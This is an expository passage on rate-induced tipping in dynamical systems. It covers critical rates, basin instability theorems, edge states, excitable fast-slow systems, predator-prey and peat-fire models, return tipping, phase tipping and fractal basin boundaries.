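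A limited shift can also exceed the critical speed for steady drift without causing tipping. For μ = 1 the steady critical speed is 1, but the peak speed at the critical rate is Δ/(Δ − 2), which is always higher.

| Length of shift Δ | Critical rate r_c | Peak speed at r_c | Time spent above speed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | none | – | – |
| 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.76 |
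| 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.85 |

When the landscape shifts 3 units at slightly below the critical rate, its speed peaks at almost three times the steady critical speed, and the ball still returns to the valley floor. While the speed is above 1, the ball has no resting place and its lag grows, but the landscape slows down before the hilltop reaches the ball. For longer shifts, the highest peak speed that avoids tipping falls towards 1. Ritchie and Sieber prove a similar result for a broad class of systems, in which the critical peak speed approaches the steady critical speed from above as shifts become longer and gentler.

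In the climate model, Δ/(Δ − w) is 12/2, so the shift that froze the planet had a peak speed about six times the critical speed for steady drift. Comparing a short shift's peak observed speed with the critical speed for steady drift would greatly exaggerate its danger.

The safe amount of excess speed depends on how long it lasts. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, studied systems that briefly pass a fold and then turn back. In their model of the Indian summer monsoon, the monsoon shuts down if the region's albedo stays above about 0.53. It recovers if the albedo exceeds this threshold for 11 time units by at most 0.02, but fails if the excess lasts 13.3 time units and peaks at 0.03. Their general rule is that the largest safe excess is inversely proportional to the square of its duration, so an excess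 that lasts twice as long can be only a quarter as large.

The rule applies to bursts of speed because, in the moving frame, v = μ is a fold. For the quadratic example, the rule predicts that the ball is safe if the excess speed multiplied by the square of its duration is less than 4. At the exact thresholds in the table, this product is 3.7 for Δ = 10, 3.1 for Δ = 4 and 2.1 for Δ = 2.5. The rule is accurate for long, gentle shifts but overestimates the safe limit for short, sharp ones. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) similarly reports that, as the excess grows, the safe duration shrinks faster than the inverse-square law predicts.

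On the critical path, the ball is at y = 0, only halfway to the hilltop, when the shift is fastest. It covers the other half as the shift slows down. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, note that at rates just above critical, the ball escapes only when λ has almost reached its final value. An observer who saw the ball still in its basin after the fastest part of the shift could therefore wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

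### A population model with an exact solution

Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, found another model that can be solved exactly, this time for any pattern of change. The Allee effect is the tendency of some populations to decline once they become too small, for instance because individuals cannot find mates. The model for a population X is

dX/dt = gX(ln K − ln X)(ln X − ln a)

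Here g sets the speed of growth and decline, K is the largest population the habitat can support, and a is the Allee threshold. If a is constant, a population above a grows towards K and a population below it dies out. In the landscape picture, K is a valley floor and a is a hilltop. Yoshioka keeps K fixed and lets a change over time, but always below K.

The usual model of the Allee effect has (K − X)(X − a) in place of the logarithms and has no explicit solution. With the logarithms, the quantity W = 1/(ln K − ln X) obeys a much simpler equation:

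dW/dt = g(W ln(K/a) − 1)

W is very large when the population is close to K and zero when the population dies out. It loses at a constant rate, g, and gains at a rate that depends on how far the threshold is below K, so the gains shrink if the threshold rises. A population can survive this if its W is high, but may die out if its W is low.

Because the equation is linear in W, Yoshioka can write down its solution and the exact time of extinction. Starting from a population X₀, extinction occurs in a finite time if

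g ∫₀^∞ exp(−g ∫₀^s ln(K/a(u)) du) ds > 1/(ln K − ln X₀)

The left side sums the threshold's influence over the whole period, so no single value of a determines the outcome. The quadratic example similarly depends on history, because a brief burst of speed does less harm than a sustained one.

In one of Yoshioka's examples, g and K are 1 and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.9, mostly between times 0.5 and 1.5. A population that starts at 0.4 is well above the initial threshold and begins to grow, but the rising threshold overtakes it and it dies out at time 9.1. According to the formula, a population must start above about 0.54 to survive. If the threshold rose later or more slowly, smaller populations would also have time to grow enough to survive.

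In the quadratic example, the stable equilibrium moves and the system falls too far behind it. In Yoshioka's model, the equilibrium stays at K, and a population that starts there never dies out, however fast the threshold rises. The threshold can overtake only a population that is still approaching K. Yoshioka calls this rate-induced tipping, but it does not meet the end-point definition, which applies to a system that started at its old equilibrium in the distant past.

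Yoshioka also fits the model to the membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives, which rose from about 215,000 in 1963 to 567,000 in 1983 and fell to 213,000 by 2023. The fitted curve follows the data closely and reaches zero in 2051. The close fit is weak evidence of rate-induced tipping, because the model has seven adjustable parameters and there are only twelve data points. The fitted threshold also starts at practically zero and ends one member short of K, which is hard to interpret as a property of real cooperatives. Yoshioka mentions ageing members and environmental decline as likely causes of the fall, and either could produce a similar curve without a threshold.

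## When a stable state persists but the system still loses it

We can calculate the critical rate exactly in the quadratic example because we can solve its equation. Few equations can be solved this way, but we can still use several theorems to determine whether a change of conditions can cause R-tipping. To apply them, we only need to know where the frozen system's stable state lies and how far its basin extends at each value of the conditions.

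The theorems apply to parameter shifts and use the end-point definition of tipping.

### Slow change along a stable path

Suppose an equilibrium stays stable along the whole path of conditions, including both ends, and never comes arbitrarily close to a bifurcation. Then for any distance, however small, there is a rate of change below which the system stays within that distance of the moving equilibrium and ends at the equilibrium's final position.

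Ashwin and colleagues proved this in a 2016 paper for a single parameter that stays between its initial and final values. Wieczorek and colleagues extended the result to several parameters changing at once and to changes that overshoot their final values. Their version also covers a system that starts away from the equilibrium but within its basin. Such a system first moves towards the equilibrium and then tracks it.

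This works because the lag is roughly the equilibrium's speed multiplied by the relaxation time, and halving r halves the speed. Slowing the change therefore shrinks the lag everywhere, as long as the relaxation time has an upper limit along the path. Staying away from bifurcations guarantees that limit, because the relaxation time grows without bound as the path approaches one.

The proof treats progress through the shift, s = rt, as an extra state variable that moves at speed r. If r is zero, s is constant, and the equilibria for all values of s form a curve that attracts nearby states. Neil Fenichel published a theorem in the 1970s showing that such a curve survives, and moves only slightly, when the equations change slightly. For small positive r, the displaced curve is therefore a path the system can follow, close to the moving equilibrium.

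The theorem gives no threshold for how slow the change must be. It also fails if the stable state disappears during part of the change. *Rate-induced tracking for concave or d-concave transitions in a time-dependent environment* (Dueñas, Longo and Obaya, 2023) describes a population that needs a minimum level of migration to stay healthy. The population survives if migration dips below that level and recovers quickly, but collapses if the dip is slow. In such systems, every sufficiently slow change causes tipping.

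An unbroken line of stable states is not enough either, if it passes through a bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues give the example

dx/dt = sin(πx)(λ + cos(πx))

with λ rising from −2 to 2. The state x = 0 is stable until λ reaches −1. Two stable states then branch off from it and slide apart, arriving at −1 and +1 when λ = 1. But the speed at x = 0 is zero for every λ, so a system that starts exactly there never leaves, even though the state has become unstable. A tiny nudge would send it along one of the branches. Ashwin and colleagues prove that, at slow enough rates, suitable nudges let a system follow any continuous route of stable states, and that the nudges can be arbitrarily small.

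### Basin instability and the rate in between

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019) introduced the term "basin instability" in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* for the condition that made tipping possible in the quadratic example. In general, a stable state is basin unstable if its position at one point on the path lies outside its basin at another point.

In the clearest case, the system's original position lies in the basin of a different stable state under the final conditions. The shift then causes tipping whenever it is fast enough. Suppose the system moves at a speed of at most M near its original position, and nearly all of the shift happens within a time T. The system then moves a distance of at most MT during that time. If T is small enough, the system is still close to its original position when the conditions have nearly reached their final values, so it is in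 the other state's basin and moves to that state.

By the slow-tracking theorem, the same shift is safe if it is very slow, so the outcome must change at some rate in between. If the system reaches a particular stable state at one rate, it also does so at all sufficiently close rates, because a small change in r barely alters the path and a basin includes a little room around each of its points. The rates that give tracking therefore form open intervals, which exclude their end points, and so do the rates that lead to another stable state. These two sets of intervals do not overlap, so they cannot cover the whole range from slow to fast. At any rate they leave out, the system ends in neither stable state. Such a rate is critical, though it need not be the only one.

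Ashwin and colleagues proved that this kind of basin instability causes tipping in systems with one state variable. Kiers and Jones (2018), in *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, proved it for systems with any number of state variables.

Kiers and Jones illustrate the result with the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. At the settings used here, the system has two stable equilibria, which are mirror images of each other, and no chaotic attractor. Kiers and Jones raise the parameter ρ, which represents the strength of heating, from 15 to 23 along a tanh curve. Both equilibria stay stable throughout. However, when they start the system at the first equilibrium's position for ρ = 15.1 and hold ρ at 22.9, it ends at the second equilibrium. The path is therefore basin unstable. When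 ρ rises at rate r = 13, the system tracks the first equilibrium, but at r = 15 it tips to the second. They test for basin instability numerically because there is no known formula for the basins of the Lorenz system.

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek study a model of plants and the herbivores that eat them. The herbivores thrive if the plants' growth rate rises slowly but die out if it rises too fast. This happens because herbivores do badly both when plants are scarce and when they are overgrown. Tall, dense vegetation is poorer food, and rabbits, for example, avoid it for fear of predators. For one choice of parameter values within the paper's ranges, the herbivores increase only while there are between about 7 and 32 grams of plants per square metre.

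These two limits do not depend on how fast the plants grow. When plant growth speeds up gradually, the herbivores multiply and keep the plants near the lower limit. When it speeds up suddenly, the plants can pass the upper limit before there are enough herbivores to hold them back. The herbivores then decline, which reduces grazing and lets the plants overgrow further. Eventually only plants remain, even though a stable state with plenty of herbivores existed throughout.

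A weaker kind of basin instability guarantees tipping only for some ways of varying the parameter. In the quadratic example with μ = 1, suppose λ rises from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0. If the change is very slow throughout, the ball tracks the valley. If it is very fast, λ is back at 0 before the ball has moved. But if λ rises quickly, pauses at 3 and then returns slowly, the ball escapes during the pause.

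For paths like this, the theorem guarantees only that some timing causes tipping. The proof uses a shift that moves slowly to a vulnerable position, quickly to the point where that position lies in another basin, and then slowly again. This shift passes through the same conditions in the same order but has a different profile. Wieczorek and colleagues point out that tipping is harder to guarantee when the profile is fixed and only r varies. They also replace basin instability with a broader condition, threshold instability, which includes boundaries that have the same stable state on both sides.

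### The same path in reverse

A path can cause tipping when followed in one direction but not in the other. In the quadratic example with μ = 1, raising λ from 0 to 3 moves the landscape left, and the hilltop can overtake the ball. Lowering λ from 3 to 0 moves the landscape right, taking the valley floor from −4 to −1 and the hilltop from −2 to +1. The hilltop moves away from the ball, so the ball only has to catch up with the valley and cannot tip, however fast λ changes.

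The test for basin instability compares the stable state's positions and basins anywhere on the path, so reversing the path does not change the result. For a particular change, however, the order matters, because the stable state's earlier positions must be compared with its later basins. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore define forward versions of their conditions, which take this order into account. If a rapid increase in some condition is dangerous, a rapid decrease may or may not be.

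### Ruling out tipping with one state variable

Ashwin and colleagues call a path forward basin stable if the stable state's basin at every moment contains all of the state's earlier positions. In a system with a single state variable, such a path cannot cause R-tipping at any rate.

A ball on a line always moves towards the current valley floor, so it can never leave the stretch of line that the floor has already covered. If every earlier floor position lies in the current basin, so does everything between them, because a basin in one dimension has no holes. The ball is therefore always in the current basin, and it rolls to the final valley floor once conditions settle.

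A small enough shift therefore never causes R-tipping, because the stable state barely moves compared with the width of its basin. R-tipping is also impossible for shifts that stay close enough to a fold, even though the basin is narrow there. The valley floor and the hilltop approach their meeting point from opposite sides, so that point separates every position of the floor from every position of the hilltop. If conditions pass the fold, B-tipping can follow.

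The theorem also helps explain the ice-albedo climate model, in which the planet froze when both albedo coefficients, a and b, changed too fast. With constant sunlight, the squares of the two equilibrium temperatures have a sum that depends only on b and a product that depends only on a. If only a changes, half the sum stays fixed and always lies between the two squares. If only b changes, the same is true of the square root of the product. For the coefficients in the earlier example, the dividing temperature is about 286.5 K in both cases. The stable temperature stays above it and the unstable one below it, so changing one coefficient cannot cause R-tipping at any speed, although a large enough change can cause B-tipping. The planet froze because a and b changed together, which raised the unstable temperature above the planet's starting temperature.

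### Why the test fails with two variables

A system with two or more variables can move away from the equilibrium while still inside its basin. It may swing around before it settles, and if conditions change partway through the swing, it can end up outside the basin.

Kiers and Jones prove this with a counterexample, adapted from a textbook. Writing u for x − λ, the equations are

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = −u + 2u³ − y(u² − u⁴ − y²)

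For fixed λ, the system has stable equilibria at u = ±0.707, with y = 0, and an unstable one at u = 0. The basin of the right-hand equilibrium is a teardrop with its sharp end at u = 0 and its round end at u = 1. At a given u, it extends to y = ±√(u² − u⁴), which is never more than 0.5 from zero. Outside this teardrop and its counterpart on the left, the system spirals off to infinity. Inside either one, it circles the equilibrium about once every 4.5 time units. Its relaxation time is 8, so it circles nearly twice before most of the displacement has gone.

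Kiers and Jones raise λ from 0 to 0.65 along a tanh curve. The system starts at x = 0.707, just inside the final basin, which begins at x = 0.65. The same holds for all the positions in between, so the path is forward basin stable. The system tracks the equilibrium when the rate r is 1 but diverges to infinity when r is 5.

At r = 5, the system drifts out through the side of the basin. When more than 99 per cent of the shift is complete, x has gone only from 0.71 to about 0.78, well within the range that the basin covers along y = 0. But y has fallen to about −0.15, and the system is still near the sharp end of the teardrop, where the basin extends only to about −0.13. A one-dimensional system could not escape this way because it has no y direction.

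An instantaneous shift would leave y at zero, and the system would recover. Sufficiently fast shifts are therefore safe, as slow ones are, so comparing only the slowest and fastest shifts would miss the intermediate rates that cause tipping.

A stronger condition, which Kiers and Jones call forward inflowing stability, rules out tipping in any number of dimensions. It requires a region around the moving equilibrium that can grow but never shrink as conditions change. At every moment, the system with conditions held fixed at their current values must flow inwards across the region's entire boundary. The final region must also lie inside the final equilibrium's basin of attraction. The system then cannot escape the region, however fast conditions change, because the flow carries it inwards and the boundary never moves inwards past it.

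Finding such a region is usually difficult, but it is much easier in monotone systems, where an increase in one variable never lowers the rate of change of another. Kiers and Jones analyse a two-variable example in which both variables equal √(b+1) at the upper stable state, −√(b+1) at the lower one and a at the unstable state between them. The system can tip from the upper state if that state's position at some moment is below a later position of the unstable state, but not if the upper state is always above all later positions of the unstable one.

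In one shift, the upper state starts at 1 and the unstable state rises from 0 to 2, past that starting point, so a fast enough change can cause tipping. In another, the upper state again starts at 1 and moves up, but the unstable state rises only to ½, so no rate of change causes tipping. For this system, as in one dimension, comparing positions on a line is enough to tell whether tipping is possible, except in borderline cases where the positions coincide.

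### Edge states

At a critical rate, the system settles on an unstable state, usually an edge state, which lies on the basin boundary. In one dimension the edge state is the hilltop, and in two dimensions it is often a saddle, like a mountain pass. A ball can roll down along the ridge to the pass, but a nudge to either side sends it into a valley. Wieczorek and colleagues define a regular edge state as one that attracts the system along the boundary and repels it in just one direction, across the boundary.

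Near the critical rate, the system approaches the edge state, stays close to it for a while and then leaves on one side or the other. If small departures from the edge state grow at rate k, getting ten times closer to the critical rate lengthens the stay by about 2.3/k. In the quadratic example with μ = 1, where k = 2, that is only about 1.15 time units. The system stays longer when the edge state repels it only weakly.

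The edge state also determines the point of no return. While conditions are changing, the dividing line between starting points that lead to tracking and those that lead to tipping consists of all the states from which the system would end at the final edge state. Its position depends on the rate of change. Wieczorek and colleagues prove that it lies close to the basin boundary of the frozen system if the change is slow. At higher rates the two can separate, so a system may still be inside the frozen basin when it is already too late to recover.

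### Computing a critical rate

To find a critical rate numerically, researchers search for a value of r at which a path connects the old stable state to the edge state of the final landscape, as the exact solution does in the quadratic example.

A computer cannot run a model from minus infinity to plus infinity. Wieczorek and colleagues get round this by replacing time with a variable s that runs from −1 to 1. Writing τ for rt, they use

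s = tanh(ατ/2)

and add the original frozen system at s = −1 and the final one at s = 1. The positive constant α must be small enough that the equations stay smooth at both ends, which is possible if conditions approach their limits exponentially fast. The result is a system with one more variable and no explicit dependence on time, so standard methods apply.

In this enlarged system, exactly one path leads away from the old stable state into the shift. The paths that end at the final edge state form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, which acts as a wall. For most values of r, the path from the old state passes to one side of the wall. At a critical rate, it lies in the wall and follows it to the edge state. Wieczorek and colleagues prove that, when the edge state is an equilibrium, an ordinary critical rate corresponds exactly to a path that connects the old state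 to the edge state and changes sides as r crosses the critical value.

The simplest numerical way to find a critical rate is trial and error. A modeller starts with one rate that gives tracking and another that gives tipping, runs the model at the rate halfway between them, and keeps the half of the interval in which the outcome changes. Twenty repetitions narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. Software that follows connecting paths can then vary a second quantity, such as the length of the shift, and trace a curve of critical rates. Unlike the theorems on basin instability, this method works even if the original stable state vanishes partway, or if the path is forward basin stable.

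The model in *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* also has an edge state, a smaller, unstable population in the middle of the habitat. At the critical rate, a population that starts out thriving at the old location approaches this smaller population at the new one. In computations for one specific model, each sufficiently long move had a single critical rate. The paper leaves open whether this is true in general, and says it is quite possible that some models switch between survival and extinction more than once as the rate increases.

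### An edge state that is a cycle

An edge state need not be an equilibrium. Suppose that the state is a point in the plane and that R is its distance from a stable equilibrium. In the frozen system, the point circles the equilibrium at angular speed ω, while

dR/dt = −R + R³

The point spirals inwards if R is less than 1 and out to infinity if R is greater than 1. The basin is a disc of radius 1, and the edge state is the circle around it. The system can travel along this circle forever but leaves it after the slightest nudge. These equations are a standard form of the subcritical Hopf bifurcation, in which an unstable cycle like this one shrinks onto the equilibrium and destroys its stability. Here the cycle stays the same size, so there is no bifurcation.

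Suppose the equilibrium moves 8 units along a straight line. If it jumps the whole distance at once, the system is left 8 units from the new equilibrium and 7 units outside the basin, so it escapes. The inward pull, R − R³, is at most 0.385, so a shift that never exceeds this speed is safe whatever the value of ω. A critical rate must lie between these extremes, and at that rate the system spirals onto the circle that bounds the basin instead of settling at a point.

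That rate depends on the rotation ω as well as the basin. When the equilibrium moves in a straight line at constant speed, a system with ω = 0 can keep up only at speeds below 0.385. With ω = 3, the rotation reduces the lag, as in the earlier spiral example, and a constant lag remains stable up to a speed of √((1 + 4ω²)/8), or about 2.15. The two systems have identical basins at every moment, but the second can follow an equilibrium that moves more than five times as fast.

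### Outside the theorems

These results cover systems that start at an equilibrium. If the original attractor is a repeating cycle, partial tipping can occur over a range of rates. For a chaotic attractor, Wieczorek and colleagues suggest finding the probability of tipping instead of a single critical rate.

The theorems also assume that conditions eventually settle, and most of the proofs by Wieczorek and colleagues require them to settle exponentially fast. The researchers expect similar results when conditions settle more slowly. Conditions that never settle are a bigger problem, because there is no final landscape and therefore no fixed edge state for the system to approach.

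Dueñas and colleagues handle some of these cases, such as populations in an environment that fluctuates forever while another condition shifts from one level to another. They replace the valley floor and the hilltop with two moving solutions, one that attracts its neighbours and one that repels them. Tipping occurs when the shift breaks the link between the past and future attracting solutions. Their results require a single state variable and a growth curve that bends downwards throughout, as in the ordinary logistic model, or whose slope does, as in common models of the Allee effect. Wieczorek and colleagues expect that, without strict assumptions, general results will be hard to obtain for systems with several variables in permanently changing conditions.

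## Temporary departures and multiple critical rates

In the simplest examples of R-tipping, a single critical rate separates safe changes from unsafe ones, and a system that tips never comes back. Other systems make a long detour and then return to the stable state they left. Some tip at intermediate rates but not at faster ones, and some have infinitely many critical rates.

### Leaving the only stable state

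O'Keeffe and Wieczorek distinguish irreversible tipping, after which a system ends up in a different state, from reversible tipping, after which it eventually returns to its original stable state. Reversible tipping can happen even if the system has no other stable state. Excitable systems, including many nerve cells, make large temporary departures of this kind.

Ashwin and colleagues explain the mechanism with a fast variable, x₁, and a slow variable, x₂:

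ε dx₁/dt = x₂ + λ + x₁(x₁ − 1)

dx₂/dt = −x₁

The number ε is small, say 0.01, so x₁ reacts about a hundred times as fast as x₂. For any fixed outside condition λ, the only equilibrium is at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −λ, where the slow variable cancels λ. This equilibrium is stable.

When λ rises, x₂ takes time to adjust, and h = x₂ + λ is the part of λ that x₂ has not yet cancelled. The fast variable x₁ settles almost immediately at a value where x₁(1 − x₁) = h. When h is below 1/4, this equation has two solutions, a stable equilibrium below x₁ = 1/2 and an unstable one above it. They merge in a fold at h = 1/4, and x₁ has no equilibrium when h is larger. The fold occurs only in the fast variable, and the full frozen system has no bifurcation.

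If λ rises at a constant speed r, h changes at speed r − x₁. At r = 0.4, h grows until x₁ reaches 0.4, and after that the system follows its moving equilibrium with a constant lag. At r = 0.6, x₁ would have to reach 0.6 to stop h from growing, but its stable values go no higher than 0.5. So h passes 0.25 and x₁ rises rapidly. The critical rate is 0.5, the fastest x₂ can respond while x₁ is settled.

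A rise that slows down can safely start faster than this. Suppose the speed of λ is ρe^(−λ), which starts at ρ when λ = 0 and then falls. For a system that starts at equilibrium with λ = 0, the critical value of ρ is about 0.99. At ρ = 0.7 the drift is too fast at first, but it slows down before x₁ reaches the fold.

In this simplest version, x₁ runs off to infinity once it has passed the fold. Ashwin and colleagues also consider a stronger slow response, such as

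dx₂/dt = −(x₁ + x₁² + x₁³ + x₁⁴ + x₁⁵)

With this response, the system returns to equilibrium from every starting state if λ is fixed. The fold is still at x₁ = 1/2, but the response now has a speed of 31/32 there, which is the new critical rate. Above this rate, with ε = 0.01, x₁ reaches about 11 before x₂ brings it back. Once λ stops rising, the system settles at its only equilibrium, so it has not tipped under the end-point definition.

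### Peat and nerve cells

The compost bomb works in much the same way, with soil temperature as the fast variable and the soil's carbon store as the slow one. Microbes give off heat as they decompose peat, and they decompose it faster in warmer soil. If the air warms slowly, the extra decomposition gradually shrinks the carbon store, which limits the heat microbes produce. In the long run, microbes can decompose only as much carbon as plants supply, whatever the air temperature. But if the air warms quickly, the soil heats up while it still holds plenty of carbon. Heat and decomposition then reinforce each other until much of the carbon is gone.

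*Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (2022) traces the name to a conceptual soil-carbon model by Luke and Cox. Ritchie and Sieber note that the system has a single, globally stable state at every fixed air temperature. Its temporary departure from that state is still very large. In *Detecting transient rate-tipping using Steklov averages and Lyapunov vectors* (2018), Hoyer-Leitzel, Nadeau and colleagues describe it as a rise of 100 °C in the Earth's temperature in about ten years, but the variable in the model is soil temperature.

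"Zombie fires" smoulder underground in peat through the winter and resurface in spring. *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* proposes that fast warming or a summer heatwave can tip peat into a hot state that lasts a long time but is not permanently stable. A temporary departure can therefore outlast the event that caused it.

Some nerve cells fire only when the applied voltage rises quickly. The fast variable in these cells is the voltage across the membrane. A rise in membrane voltage opens channels that push it up further, while slower changes in the channels oppose the increase. These slower changes keep up when the applied voltage rises gradually, so the cell does not fire, but when it rises quickly, the membrane voltage shoots up before they take effect, and the cell fires and then recovers.

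### How large a departure counts

In systems like these, which have no edge state, the critical rate depends on how large a departure counts as tipping. If conditions shift to a new level and stay there, a slightly different rate gives a slightly different path to the same equilibrium. The size of the largest departure therefore changes continuously with the rate.

The change can still be very steep. In the example with x₁ and x₂, when ε is small, a tiny increase in the rate turns a minor departure into a huge one. Within that narrow range of rates, the system moves slowly along the unstable values of x₁ before it either drops back or rises sharply. Mathematicians call such paths canards and this kind of soft boundary a quasithreshold.

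The critical rate therefore depends slightly on whether tipping is defined as x₁ exceeding 1 or exceeding 10. If ε is very small, the two cut-offs give almost the same critical rate. If the fast and slow variables react at similar speeds, the departure grows gradually with the rate, and the critical rate depends largely on the choice of cut-off.

A cut-off based on distance can also fail to distinguish a slow drift from a sudden collapse. Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues study a model of a resource and its consumers in which a parameter falls steadily. The resource drifts away from its moving equilibrium at every rate, so a distance test with any radius below 6 would count every run as tipping. But the resource crashes to zero within a short time only if the parameter falls by at least 0.002 per time unit.

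They therefore measure how strongly a path attracts or repels its neighbours over a short time. In their examples, a sudden change in this measure appears to accompany tipping, though they present the result as heuristic. The method also needs a cut-off, which applies to how abrupt the departure is rather than how large.

### When the collapse is permanent

The same fast-slow mechanism can end in extinction. Vanselow and colleagues' model, in which gradual habitat loss causes a collapse, has no stable state without prey. After the collapse, prey numbers fall to unrealistically low levels, but the few that remain multiply again once the predators have declined. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* treats this recovery as an artefact of the model and removes it by adding an Allee effect:

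ε du/dt = u(1 − φu)(u − a) − uv

dv/dt = v(u − 1)

Here u is the number of prey, v the number of predators and a the Allee threshold, all in scaled units. The parameter φ rises as the habitat deteriorates. The two species can coexist at u = 1 and v = (1 − φ)(1 − a), so a poorer habitat supports fewer predators but the same number of prey.

The predators must decline to follow this moving equilibrium, and they do so only while u is below 1. But the prey variable has a fold, which is at u ≈ 0.95 for a = 0.5 and a starting value of φ ≈ 0.717, so prey can fall by only about 5 per cent before they crash. If the habitat deteriorates too quickly, there are still too many predators when the prey reach this limit. The prey then fall below the Allee threshold, where they decline even without predators, and the predators starve.

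The critical rate is approximately (1 − a)(2 − a)δ/2, where δ is the distance between the starting value of φ and the value at which coexistence becomes unstable. With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 0.019, and a more accurate version of the formula gives 0.021. Halving δ roughly halves the critical rate. In both predator-prey models, the fold determines when the collapse begins, but whether the collapse is reversible depends on what happens to a very small prey population.

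### When faster is safer

The systems so far become more vulnerable as the change speeds up. This need not be true if conditions change and then return to their original level. Ritchie and colleagues show why with their tilted fold, in which the stable state moves as it approaches a bifurcation:

dx/dt = −x[(x − A − sλ)² + λ]

When λ is negative, there is a stable state at A + sλ + √(−λ) and an unstable one at A + sλ − √(−λ), where s sets the tilt. They merge in a fold at λ = 0. If the system tips, it falls to another stable state at x = 0. With A = 3.2, s = 4 and λ = −0.5, the upper stable state is at 1.91 and the unstable one at 0.49.

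If λ rises to −0.1 and stays there, the stable state moves up to 3.12 and the unstable one to 2.48, which is past the system's original position. The system keeps up with the stable state at r = 1 but tips at r = 3. When λ rises and stays there, the system can tip without crossing the fold if the rise is between about 0.29 and 0.5, where the fold lies. Each rise in this range has a single critical rate, which is lower for larger rises.

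If λ returns to its starting level immediately after the peak, as fast as it rose, there are two critical rates for some peaks just short of the fold. Ritchie and colleagues show three runs with the same peak. At r = 0.5, the system tracks its moving equilibrium. At r = 0.9, it would have tipped if λ had stayed at the peak, but the reversal prevents this. At r = 1.7, it tips despite the reversal. At much higher rates, the system again avoids tipping because the pulse ends before the system has moved far.

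If the peak goes slightly past the fold, there can be three critical rates, which separate four outcomes:

| Speed of the pulse | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow | Tips | Conditions stay beyond the fold long enough for the system to fall |
| Moderate | Safe | The system keeps up on the way to the fold, and the overshoot is brief |
| Fast | Tips | The system falls too far behind on the way up |
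| Very fast | Safe | The pulse ends before the system can respond |

A safe overshoot in this model requires an approach slow enough for the system to keep up and a reversal fast enough to limit the time beyond the fold. A single rate parameter controls both speeds, so a faster reversal also makes the approach more dangerous. A pulse that rises slowly and falls quickly could avoid both problems, but only because this fold tilts upwards.

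Ritchie and colleagues found the same pattern in more detailed models, with up to two critical rates for plants and herbivores and up to three for the Atlantic overturning circulation.

### Reversing too quickly

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek point out that when a system is close to a fold, moving conditions back as fast as possible can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. They call this return tipping.

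Ritchie and colleagues demonstrate it by tilting the fold the other way, with s = −4 and A = 1.5. At λ = −0.1, close to the fold, the stable state is at 2.22 and the unstable one at 1.58. Moving λ back to −0.5 raises them to 4.21 and 2.79. This more than doubles the gap between them, so the system would be much safer at the new stable state. But the new unstable state is above the system's old position of 2.22. At r = 1 the system follows the stable state to its new position, while at r = 3 it fails to keep up and falls to zero.

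The system's behavior as it approaches the fold does not reveal this danger. As in the quadratic example, the system can tip only when the parameter changes in one direction, which here is back away from the fold.

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek also map "points of no return", the combinations of size and speed at which reversing the change no longer prevents tipping. With an upward tilt, these can occur before conditions reach the fold, as in the run at r = 1.7, so turning back before the critical level may be too late.

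### Cycles that tip from only some phases

Partial tipping, in which a system tips from some points of a repeating cycle but not from others, also makes the critical rate less clear-cut. *Rate-induced tipping from periodic attractors* gives an example in which a state circles a centre at a distance of 0.34, and the centre then moves 8 units along a straight line. If the state's distance from the centre exceeds 0.94, it spirals off to infinity.

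At r = 0.1, the state stays with the moving cycle whatever its phase (its position on the circle). Above about r = 0.133, it escapes from some phases but not others. By r = 0.2, it escapes from every phase. The outcome at r = 0.15 therefore depends on the phase, so a single run can't show that this rate is safe or that tipping is inevitable.

For some settings, the paper also reports isolated rates at which one path ends exactly at the unstable centre of the final cycle, although the system tracks the cycle at slightly higher or lower rates. This "invisible" tipping meets the formal definition but would be practically impossible to observe, because the slightest disturbance would return the state to the cycle.

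In *Phase tipping*, Alkhayuon, Tyson and Wieczorek (2021) show why phase matters in two predator-prey models with parameter values based on the Canada lynx and the snowshoe hare. Both populations rise and fall in a regular cycle, but they can also die out because of an Allee effect. The food available to the hares jumps between random levels and stays at each for a random number of years.

In one set of 1,000 simulations, all of these levels were below the bifurcation at which the cycle disappears. Each run continued until the populations tipped towards extinction, which happened after a drop in food during one part of the cycle. When there are many lynx and hare numbers are already falling fast, less food speeds up the decline and can take the hares past the Allee threshold. When hares are multiplying and lynx are scarce, the same drop slows or reverses the hares' growth, but there are too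 few lynx to push them past the threshold.

Alkhayuon and colleagues prove that, for a single sudden jump, tipping depends on phase if part of the old cycle lies inside the new cycle's basin and part lies outside it. This test is not conclusive when jumps follow one another quickly. A second jump may return the populations to a safe basin before they die out, which the researchers call a rescue event. It may also tip populations that would have survived either jump alone, because the first jump has moved them away from their usual cycle.

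### Infinitely many critical rates

A system can be just as unpredictable when it starts from a simple equilibrium. In *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, Wang, Zheng and Altmann (2026) found infinitely many critical rates in systems whose final basin has a fractal boundary.

Their simplest example has one variable, x, which changes in steps. With conditions fixed at λ = 0, it has a stable state at about 3.06. Any x above 4/3 goes to this state, and any x below 0 goes to minus infinity. Between 0 and 4/3, each step stretches distances at least threefold. Some values eventually land above 4/3 and others below 0, while the rest keep returning to the middle region, where later steps divide them again. Safe and unsafe starting points are therefore interleaved at ever smaller scales.

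Wang and colleagues shift this landscape by 4 units at different rates. The system always tracks when r is below about 0.771 and always tips when r is above about 1.073. As r increases between these values, the system's position near the end of the shift moves across the finely divided region, and the outcome switches each time that position crosses a boundary. The system ends in one state at r = 0.96243528753 and in another at a rate one billionth higher.

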